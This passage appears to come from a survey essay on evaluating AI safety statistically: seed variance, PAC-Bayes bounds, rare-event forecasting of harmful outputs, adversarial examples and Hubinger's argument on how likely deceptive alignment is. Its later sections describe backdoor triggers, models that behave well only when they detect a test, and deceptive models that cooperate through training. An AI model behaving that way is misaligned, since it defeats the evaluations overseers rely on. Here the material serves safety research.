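An average over training runs may not describe any single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums. At many model sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. If half the runs score 90% and half score 10%, the mean is 50%, but no run scores near that. Physicists would say such a score does not self-average.

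Some apparent differences between runs are noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true error was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between runs.

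*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models that differed only in their seeds. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models. Larger models reconverged faster, which is encouraging for generalising from one large model to another. But the models agreed less reliably on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones.

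Two studies also differ on how much the seed matters. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three seeds gave similar results on most of a large set of grammatical tests, with a median disagreement of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the fine-tuning seed shifted a model's benchmark score by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which the seed used to fine-tune a model on harmless data also affected its overall harmfulness.

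These results suggest that training runs agree best where training data are plentiful, but safety researchers are often more interested in cases where data are scarce.

### What a PAC-Bayes bound certifies

Learning theorists have bounds that cover a whole distribution of networks at once. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of a network drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, gives a simple version for networks that classify every training example correctly:

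$$\epsilon\lesssim\frac{-\log P(S)-\log\delta}{m}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on new inputs from the training distribution, averaged over networks drawn from the posterior, and $m$ is the number of training examples. The term $P(S)$ is the probability that a network with random weights, drawn from the prior, labels the whole training set $S$ correctly, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the training set is so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

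With 10,000 examples, $P(S)=e^{-500}$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 5%. If the task has two possible labels and the prior makes every labelling equally likely, $P(S)$ is $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound is about 69%, which is worse than random guessing. The bound is useful only when the prior favours functions that fit the data. According to Louis, it gave fairly tight predictions for real networks on standard image sets, and it correctly rose as researchers replaced more labels with random ones.

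A more general bound allows any distribution $Q$ over networks, provided that the prior $P$ does not depend on the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[R(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R$ is the true error and $\hat R$ is the error on the training set. The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to networks that fit the data, the divergence equals $-\log P(S)$.

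To certify one particular network, an analyst would have to put all of $Q$ on a single point. When the weights are continuous and the prior is spread over them, this makes the divergence infinite and the bound useless. Adding random noise to the trained weights keeps the divergence finite, but the bound then covers the average performance of the noisy copies, not the trained network itself.

The same average can also describe very different situations. If the average error is 5%, every network might be wrong on 5% of inputs, or one network in twenty might be wrong on all of them. From the average alone, the most we can conclude about a single draw is a bound such as "at most one network in ten is wrong more than half the time". This bound applies only if the network is drawn from $Q$. Louis notes that the theorem behind the simple version covers only exact Bayesian sampling, and developers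 don't train networks that way.

### Whether training samples from the posterior

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that gradient descent tends to find what the posterior favours, and under certain conditions it would approximately do so. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of data. With a constant learning rate, SGD moves towards a minimum and then fluctuates around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits are distributed approximately like the posterior near that minimum. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this match requires the noise in the gradients to be equally strong in every direction and to stay the same throughout. There is no general reason to expect this with real data. Even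 if SGD matches the posterior around one minimum, it may have reached a minimum that the posterior does not favour.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the match in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Skalse, whose view of training draws on this kind of evidence, was a co-author. The team trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They recorded how each run labelled 100 test images, counting each distinct labelling as one function. They then took a million samples from an approximation to the posterior.

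There are about $10^{30}$ possible labellings of 100 images, but the same few dozen accounted for 90% of the probability in both samples. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities usually agreed within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, architectures and datasets, and concluded that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

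This is strong evidence that the posterior is a good guide to what training typically produces on such tasks, but weaker evidence about the exceptions. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.96% of the posterior draws but only 97.7% of the training runs. So about 23,000 of the million runs ended in functions that a million posterior draws never produced. If unsafe networks are rare, they could well be among runs like these.

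The experiment has two other limitations. Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, which describes an infinitely wide network. They also treated two networks as the same function if the networks agreed on 100 images of a familiar kind, even if they differed on other inputs. By a similar standard, many of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs would have looked almost identical.

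### Solutions that are rare but easy to find

The match can fail badly in a simpler model. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) studies a single layer of $N$ weights, each either +1 or −1, that has to learn random patterns. Solutions exist as long as there are fewer than about 0.83 patterns per weight. The standard calculation from statistical physics, which counts every solution equally, shows that nearly all solutions are isolated, meaning that an algorithm would have to flip a number of weights proportional to $N$ to get from one to another. Some simple algorithms still find solutions at up to about 0.75 patterns per weight, although this isolation suggests that solutions should be extremely hard to find.

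The algorithms were finding a different kind of solution, one that occurs in dense clusters. Isolated solutions exponentially outnumber the clustered ones, so the standard calculation is "effectively blind" to the clusters. To describe them, Baldassi and colleagues multiplied the weight of each solution by $\mathcal N^{y}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the number of other solutions at a chosen distance and $y$ sets how much neighbours count.

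Suppose a million solutions have one neighbour each, and a cluster contains another thousand solutions with a thousand neighbours each. With $y=0$, the standard calculation, a random draw lands in the cluster about 0.1% of the time. With $y=1$ it lands there half the time, and with $y=2$ it lands there 99.9% of the time.

*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same pattern for weights with more than two possible values. The pattern may not carry over to ordinary networks, whose weights are continuous. In those networks, the posterior already assigns more probability to regions with many good solutions, which may be why Mingard and colleagues found much better agreement.

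This is partly encouraging for macroscopic theories, because the methods of physics could describe the atypical solutions once researchers knew to look for them. It also helped in this case that the algorithms found clustered solutions, which generalised better than typical ones. But a proof that typical solutions were safe would not have applied to the ones the algorithms found.

### A good solution that does not last

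The solution a developer gets can also depend on when training stops. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of input-output pairs. In each sequence, a hidden linear rule from a fixed list of $M$ generated the outputs, with some noise, and the transformer had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs.

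The transformer can do well in two ways. It can use ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule, which also works for rules it has never seen. Or it can memorise the list of training rules and work out which one best fits the sequence, which gives lower loss on those rules but fails on new ones.

With 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first approached ridge regression and later shifted to memorisation, and their error on new rules fell and then rose again. With 362 rules or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. A tester who approved a transformer from the first group when its error on new rules was lowest would have approved a strategy that disappeared with further training.

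Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity in singular learning theory. Ridge regression is simpler than memorising but slightly less accurate, so networks should use it early in training and memorise later. As the list of rules grows, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, so the switch should come later. Their LLC estimates broadly fit this account. For networks that memorised, the estimate rose with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the temporary phase began to appear. However, it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 rules.

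The Bayesian theory also predicts that every transformer will eventually leave ridge regression, because memorising always has the lower loss. The transformers with long lists stayed, however, and Carroll and colleagues could not say why. These transformers may have lacked capacity or needed more training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning here. Grokking is also hard to explain, because it ends in a simpler solution and the theory's two leading terms don't account for a fall in complexity.

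### What the LLC says about an individual

Advocates of singular learning theory have a good reply to much of this. They estimate the LLC on one trained network, using the weights a company would deploy, so those weights need not be typical. An estimate can therefore serve as the measurement $r$ in Bayes' rule, which neither an average over seeds nor a PAC-Bayes bound can do.

How far it shifts the odds is a separate question. The LLC is a property of an individual network, but the theorem that connects it to error on new data averages over the posterior. In practice, the estimate may not even describe the individual network, since Ji and colleagues found that the standard sampler could move far from the trained network.

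Near the point where the two estimates crossed in the experiments by Carroll and colleagues, a tester could not have told from the LLC which strategy a network used. Baldassi and colleagues found a more striking example of different networks that look alike, in a version of their model where another network, the "teacher", supplies the labels. Among the solutions that algorithms found, those with more crowded surroundings tended to generalise better. But the teacher's own weights, which are right on every input, are isolated, and their surroundings look just like those of a typical solution, which makes many mistakes on new inputs.

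The BERT experiments are more encouraging. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which Juneja and colleagues looked for low-loss paths between the 100 networks. The networks that had learned to use syntax lay in one basin of the loss landscape, and the networks that relied on which words the sentences shared lay in another. So the landscape did contain information about behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. But this method compares pairs of networks, so a researcher can label a basin only if she already knows how at least one of the networks behaves.

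The same 100 networks would make a good test of the LLC. A researcher could estimate it for each network using only ordinary sentences, predict which networks would fail when subject and object change places, and then check. The more cleanly the estimates separated the networks that failed from those that didn't, the more an estimate for a new network would change the odds that it fails. Calibrating the LLC for dangerous behaviour in the same way would require networks already known to be safe or unsafe, and researchers would have to assume that the new network resembled them. Until somebody has done this, researchers can estimate an individual network's LLC but mostly don't know what it implies about that network's safety.

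### Testing one fixed network against new requirements

Another option is to test the network that will be released and prove something about the test. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework for this called Aligned-PAC learning. It uses a large population $\mathcal T$ of specific requirements instead of one training objective. Each requirement $t$ has its own loss, its own distribution of test cases and a limit $\tau_t$ on the average loss.

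For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid hazards. Hazards are rare, so a model can get better at imitating human drivers on average while getting worse at avoiding hazards. A separate requirement for hazard avoidance limits how badly the model may do at it, and better driving on empty roads cannot make up for exceeding that limit.

Let $r_t(h)$ be the average loss of network $h$ on the test cases for requirement $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any distribution $\mathcal Q$ of requirements, the risk is the average squared violation,

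$$R(h;\mathcal Q)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\left[\max(0,\;r_t(h)-\tau_t)^2\right],$$

and the misalignment gap is

$$G(h)=R(h;\mathcal T)-R(h;\mathcal T_{\mathrm{tr}}),$$

where $\mathcal T_{\mathrm{tr}}$ contains the requirements used in training. A large gap means that success in training overstates how well the network meets requirements in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is small too, since a network that fails everything equally has no gap.

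To estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, an evaluator needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ fresh requirements. For an accuracy of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements with ten test cases each, plus the same number of test cases from the training requirements. An accuracy of 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, even if it is given the exact score on each requirement. Squaring the violations also makes them look small, since a risk of 0.01 could mean that the network exceeds every limit by 0.1.

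A pass/fail certificate requires less testing, because the number of requirements grows only as $1/\epsilon$. Suppose an evaluator draws 600 requirements, runs 35 test cases for each, and accepts the network only if it passes them all. A network that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements would have at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Lowering that 1% to one in a million would take about six million requirements.

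These results hold for the single network under test, however it was trained, so they require no theory of learning. They don't depend on whether SGD samples from the posterior or whether other seeds would have turned out differently.

The guarantee depends instead on how the evaluator obtains the requirements. She must finalize the network first, then draw each requirement independently from the same population $\mathcal T$. If she uses the results to improve the network or to choose between several, she needs new requirements or a different analysis. Above all, $\mathcal T$ has to represent what people want, and a million near-duplicate requirements would add little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a representative population. They suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the network under test. The test cases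 must also resemble real use closely enough that the network behaves the same way in both.

They also leave open how many requirements a network must meet in training before it will meet new ones. An answer would tell developers how to produce a network that passes. This is a question for learning theory, because the answer depends on how networks generalise. But even a perfect score on every requirement in $\mathcal T$ would leave some risk of rare failures, because each requirement limits only an average over its test cases.

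## Averages, concentration and rare dangerous behaviour

An average over many test cases is reliable in the sense that a second evaluator who draws fresh cases will get almost the same number. Statistical physics explains why, and the same explanation shows which quantities lack this stability.

### What makes an average stable

A quantity $X_N$, measured in a system of size $N$, is self-averaging if its relative variance vanishes as the system grows:

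$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_N)}{\mathbb{E}[X_N]^2}\to 0\quad\text{as }N\to\infty .$$

The mean and variance of the total energy of $N$ independent molecules both grow in proportion to $N$, so the standard deviation divided by the mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $10^{22}$ molecules, the energy typically differs from its mean by about one part in $10^{11}$. Measuring the energy of one litre of air therefore gives a close estimate for any other litre under the same conditions.

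Concentration inequalities give bounds for systems of finite size. A standard one is McDiarmid's. Suppose $f$ depends on $n$ independent inputs, and changing the $i$-th input alone can change $f$ by at most $c_i$. Then

$$P\left(|f-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

The bound is strong when $f$ changes slowly with each input. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one of $n$ test examples moves the average loss by at most $1/n$. With a million examples, the chance that the average is off by more than 0.003 is then less than one in 30 million. (A language model's loss has no upper limit, so in practice an analyst has to cap it or use a related inequality.)

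The free energy per sample is as stable across datasets as the average loss, because replacing one training sample changes $nL_n(\theta)$ by at most 1 at every $\theta$ and so changes $F_n$ by at most 1. However, for a million samples the inequality still allows the total free energy to vary by several hundred nats, and a solution with $\lambda=50$ has a complexity term of 691 nats at that size. The inequality therefore guarantees that the leading term of the free energy is stable across datasets, but it may not guarantee this for the smaller term that measures complexity.

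A model might act harmfully only when 27 yes-or-no features of its input are all on. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the model acts harmfully on about one input in 134 million. Changing a single feature can switch the behaviour from harmless to harmful, so every $c_i$ is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound.

If each query independently has probability $p$ of causing a failure, the number of failures in $N$ queries has a relative variance of $(1-p)/(Np)$. For rare failures, this is small, and the number of failures predictable, only when $N$ is far above $1/p$. For $p=10^{-8}$, the relative variance is about 100 for a million queries and 0.1 for a billion. The number of failures can therefore be predictable in deployment even if it is mostly due to chance in testing, where there are far fewer queries.

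### One failure in a hundred million queries

If one case in 100 million is a failure that adds 10 nats of loss, the average loss rises by only 0.0000001 nats, and many dangerous mistakes would add even less. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a driving model that is equally likely to hit a rare obstacle or go around it. If the driver it imitates went around, the model's loss on that example is only 0.69 nats.

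If a model fails on one in 100 million queries, testers who try a million random queries will see no failure 99% of the time. But people send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion queries, the model would fail about ten times a day.

A million clean tests give some assurance. After $n$ clean tests, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$, or 3 in a million here. The two-sided interval in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.7 in a million. Even the lower figure would allow up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100 million would take about 300 million clean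 tests.

Nazeri and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the risk from a given prompt. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probabilities of the harmful branches that a search finds add up to no more than the true probability of harm, even if the search misses others. So this method can prove that a model is too dangerous, sometimes with few samples, but not that it is safe.

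### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Extreme-value theory can estimate the chance of events rarer than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to language models.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that is refused in every trial may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Even a test with no failures is informative, because some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

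Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory allows only a few shapes for the far tail of a distribution, under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues use one called the Gumbel, and their forecast takes the form

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

They fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, then extrapolate. Suppose $-\log Q(n)$ halves whenever $n$ grows tenfold:

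| Worst query in | $-\log Q(n)$ | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A developer who tests 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful answers, but could forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that gets a harmful answer about one in every seven times it is asked.

The team tested such forecasts on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. The team also forecast how many queries would exceed a danger threshold. The Gumbel method, which uses the ten worst test queries, was wrong by less than one order of magnitude on average, while a log-normal distribution fitted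 to all the test queries was wrong by more than three. The worst queries in a small test were therefore a reasonably good guide to the worst in a larger one, and a much better guide than typical queries.

The method also worked for forecasting how often different instructions about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's role, for example as a health assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal fit.

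Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the worst, and the team checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. More fundamentally, the extrapolation assumes that the worst queries in deployment will be more extreme examples of what the test already contains. If a model has a backdoor and none of the test queries contains its trigger, the ten worst queries show only how reliably the model refuses ordinary requests.

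### Making the rare event common

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of these is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, which gives a total of 0.1 failures in 1,000 answers, or an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000. On five small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

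The risk was very sensitive to wording. The estimated chance that Phi-4, one of the models, would help a user make someone feel inferior because of their gender was about 5 in a trillion for the original question and 1.5 in a thousand for one rewording. Nobody could check the first figure by direct sampling, but the team confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

The estimates for 30% of the rewordings predicted the worst risk among the rest quite well. This is encouraging, but a random split can put rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes the forecast easier. Angell and colleagues also note that the AI judge that labels answers as harmful can be wrong, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause harm the judge doesn't detect.

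Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers whose internal representations suggest that harm is likely to follow.

### How physicists treat rare events

Statistical physics has its own theory of rare events, called large-deviation theory. Let $A_N$ be the average of $N$ independent copies of a random quantity $X$. For a value $a$ away from the mean, the theory gives

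$$P(A_N\approx a)\approx e^{-N I(a)},\qquad I(a)=\max_k\left(ka-\log\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]\right).$$

The rate $I(a)$ is zero at the mean and rises on either side. The term $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]$ is, up to sign, a kind of free energy, so physicists can calculate the probability of rare events as well as typical behaviour, using much the same tools for both.

Large-deviation theory also shows how badly a bell curve can underestimate the chance of rare events. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, and at least 50 mistakes cause a disaster. A bell curve with the right mean and variance gives a probability of disaster of roughly $10^{-35}$. Large-deviation theory gives roughly $10^{-18}$, which is about $10^{17}$ times higher.

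To study such an event, a physicist changes the probabilities so that it becomes typical. Here she would make each mistake about 5.2 times as likely relative to a correct step, which raises the error rate to 5% and makes 50 mistakes the expected outcome. In general, for a score $\phi(x)$ that is high when the rare event occurs, she samples from

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{k\phi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(k)},$$

where $Z(k)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. She then reweights the samples to recover the original probabilities, which is again importance sampling.

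Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, would write something very hard to read. With a similar number of generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could, though they trusted the smallest estimates only to within an order of magnitude. Many of the hardest passages were one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than complicated sentences. These passages resembled nothing in the training data, yet the model still assigned them fairly high probability. Rare behaviour can therefore come from a different mechanism than typical behaviour, and sampling the tail can expose it.

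This works best when the score rises gradually on the way to the rare event. A count of mistakes does, so it indicates whether the sampler is getting closer. With a backdoor that needs an exact phrase, the score may not change until the whole phrase is present. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that a researcher would need a smoother substitute that correlates with the behaviour of interest. To construct one for a backdoor, the researcher would probably need to know something about the mechanism already.

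### Estimating a risk without finding an example

Importance sampling has to find some examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need no such examples. They tested transformers of one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as fragments of Python code. For each of 256 selected tokens, they estimated how often a random input would make the model choose that token next. The true probabilities, found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

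Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by gradients toward inputs that produced the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the activations just before the output and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Treating the parts as independent is a simple use of the presumption of independence from heuristic arguments. The fourth fitted a bell curve.

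Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But Wu and Hilton describe a model on which searching would fail. It outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of the code's probability, one in $2^{256}$.

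Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate this probability, because uncorrelated parts of an activation can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into stages. If a score has a one in ten chance of passing each of eight successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, its chance of passing all eight is one in 100 million. A researcher can estimate each stage with a modest number of samples. Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations instead of text, so they don't need to find an input that causes the failure. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than quadratic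 logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer might prefer it for a catastrophic risk, where an underestimate could lead to release.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also works in stages but needs only a model's answers. It estimated the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's representation of its tokens, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

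These experiments show that researchers can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by ordinary testing. But the experiments that used model internals covered only single tokens in very small models, and the tests of frontier models covered long answers, which are easy to recognise.

### When concentration predicts weakness

Theories of the typical case can also help us understand worst cases. In high dimensions, concentration can imply that nearly every input lies close to one on which the model fails.

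Suppose inputs have $d$ independent coordinates, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and a model fails on a region of probability $p$. The distance from a random input to that region is a function that changes slowly, because moving the input by some amount can change the distance by no more than that amount. The distance therefore concentrates around a typical value. It is also zero with probability $p$, so the typical value can't be large. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this exact. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, then

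$$P(\text{distance}\le r)\ge\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r\right).$$

For a failure rate of one in 100 million, at least half of all inputs are within a distance of 5.6 of a failure and 99% are within 7.9, however many coordinates the inputs have. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical input has length 100, so changing an input by about 6% of that length is enough to cause a failure for at least half of inputs. An attacker could spread that change evenly, altering each coordinate by about 0.06. Researchers call inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake adversarial examples.

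In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere. If a model gets a small, fixed fraction of the sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the dimension $d$ grows. They also trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. A network could make no mistakes on millions of random points, yet a deliberate search still found errors. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to other data distributions and showed that for some classification problems, every classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

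These theorems depend on how the data are spread out. The bounds may be weak for real images, which occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Sentences also can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. An error near an ordinary input may be harmless or hard to find. But where the assumptions hold, even a tiny average error rate implies that the model is vulnerable to an attacker. A theory of typical inputs can thus reveal a worst-case danger more easily than it can rule one out.

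### Attackers and recognised tests

Every probability in these methods is relative to a distribution of inputs, but an attacker doesn't draw inputs from that distribution. In the Phi-4 example, someone who tried 25 ordinary rewordings and kept the most effective one would have raised the estimated risk by a factor of about 300 million.

One response is to include attackers in the distribution. *SCARCE* (2026) concerns the probability of a violation when a fraction $\eta$ of users are adversarial. Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in 100 million queries and attackers once in a hundred. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and everyone sends equally many queries, the overall rate is about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the attackers. This figure holds only while attackers keep using the same methods. If one of them publishes a jailbreak that works every time,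 the rate for attackers rises a hundredfold even if the model doesn't change. Jones and colleagues also exclude attackers who adapt to the model from their forecasts.

Harm may also depend on a condition that all queries share. If a model misbehaves only after a certain date, a million tests run before that date are no better than one. The bound of 3 in a million doesn't apply, because it assumes that each test is drawn independently from the conditions of use.

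A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test causes the same problem, because extreme-value forecasts would then extrapolate from elicitation probabilities that its test behaviour has kept low. Jones and colleagues suggest running their forecasts on live traffic, which would make the evaluation more like deployment. But a model that does serious harm only when a rare opportunity arises might show no increase in risk beforehand.

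Wu and Hilton propose a way to look for deceptive alignment before deployment. An evaluator would define a distribution over inputs wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under it. In principle, this distribution includes the inputs that would convince the model it was no longer being tested.

However, the probabilities could be extremely small. If the model acts only on one sequence of ten tokens, and the distribution picks each token uniformly from 50,000, the sequence has a probability of about $10^{-47}$. An estimator would have to distinguish this from zero, whereas the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of about $10^{-9}$. The definition of catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that a safe model would never meet it by accident, even on nonsense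 inputs. The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues hope for, based on separation of scales, would face the same demand if its set of permitted perturbations included the trigger.

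## Posterior geometry and the likelihood of deceptive alignment

How hard an evaluator should look for a hidden trigger depends partly on how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model. Tests during training can't measure this likelihood, because a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an honest one during training. The likelihood depends on the training process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Singular learning theory describes one such bias precisely, but the arguments about deception began with looser ideas about how simple deceptive and honest models are and how many of each exist.

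### Hubinger's case from simplicity and path dependence

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment, argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training will produce it by default. He compares three kinds of model, all of which understand exactly what their developers want and do it throughout training:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built into it.
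- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, such as an instruction to find out what certain people want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and cooperates in order to get through training.

Which of these a developer gets may depend on how much the things a network happens to learn during training affect the final model. This is called path dependence. If it is high, similar runs can end in very different models, as they did with the 100 copies of BERT. If it is low, nearly every run ends in the same solution, and only its properties matter. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' results, but he made a case for each.

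For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger considers how training might change a model step by step. An agent learning to collect coins in a video game first picks up rough substitutes for the goal, such as moving right. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect these substitutes before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because each improvement to a substitute helps less than the last, while a better understanding of the world keeps improving performance. The corrigible route requires a pointer to the goal that is right in every case. A duckling, for example, identifies its mother as the first thing it sees, which fails if a human hatches the egg.

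The deceptive route is shorter because training only has to turn the substitute goal into a long-term one. An agent that understands training and has the long-term goal of collecting coins will work out that it should do whatever training rewards for now. From then on, a better understanding of the developers' wishes improves its score. Its own goal no longer affects the score, so gradient descent gets no signal to correct it.

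Under low path dependence, Hubinger compares the simplicity and speed of internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models. All three need roughly the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so he attributes the difference to their goals. An internally aligned model has to encode everything the developers want, and a corrigible one has to encode the right pointer to what they want. A deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal, so its advantage grows as the developers' wishes become more complicated.

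Deception takes extra computation, because the model has to work out from its own goal that it should cooperate. But Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast computation will prevent deception. In one experiment on translation, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text, which suggests that developers who want capable models will not favour speed.

Hubinger limited the argument to complicated training objectives, and he guessed that models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive. He also said the size of the bias matters. If training favours deception by 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, a modest intervention might reverse the bias. If it favours deception by 10,000 bits, developers may have to change training fundamentally. He did not know which figure was closer.

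A reader of the talk objected to the comparison of goals because a deceptive model must already represent what training rewards, and have some way of looking it up, to behave well in training. An honest model could use the same representation and lookup method, so the saving might be small. Hubinger's argument relies on the deceiver working out what to do while it runs, without storing the answer in its weights. But another reader suggested that an honest model might do this too, with the goal of finding out what its developers want and then doing it.

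### Counting goals and counting functions

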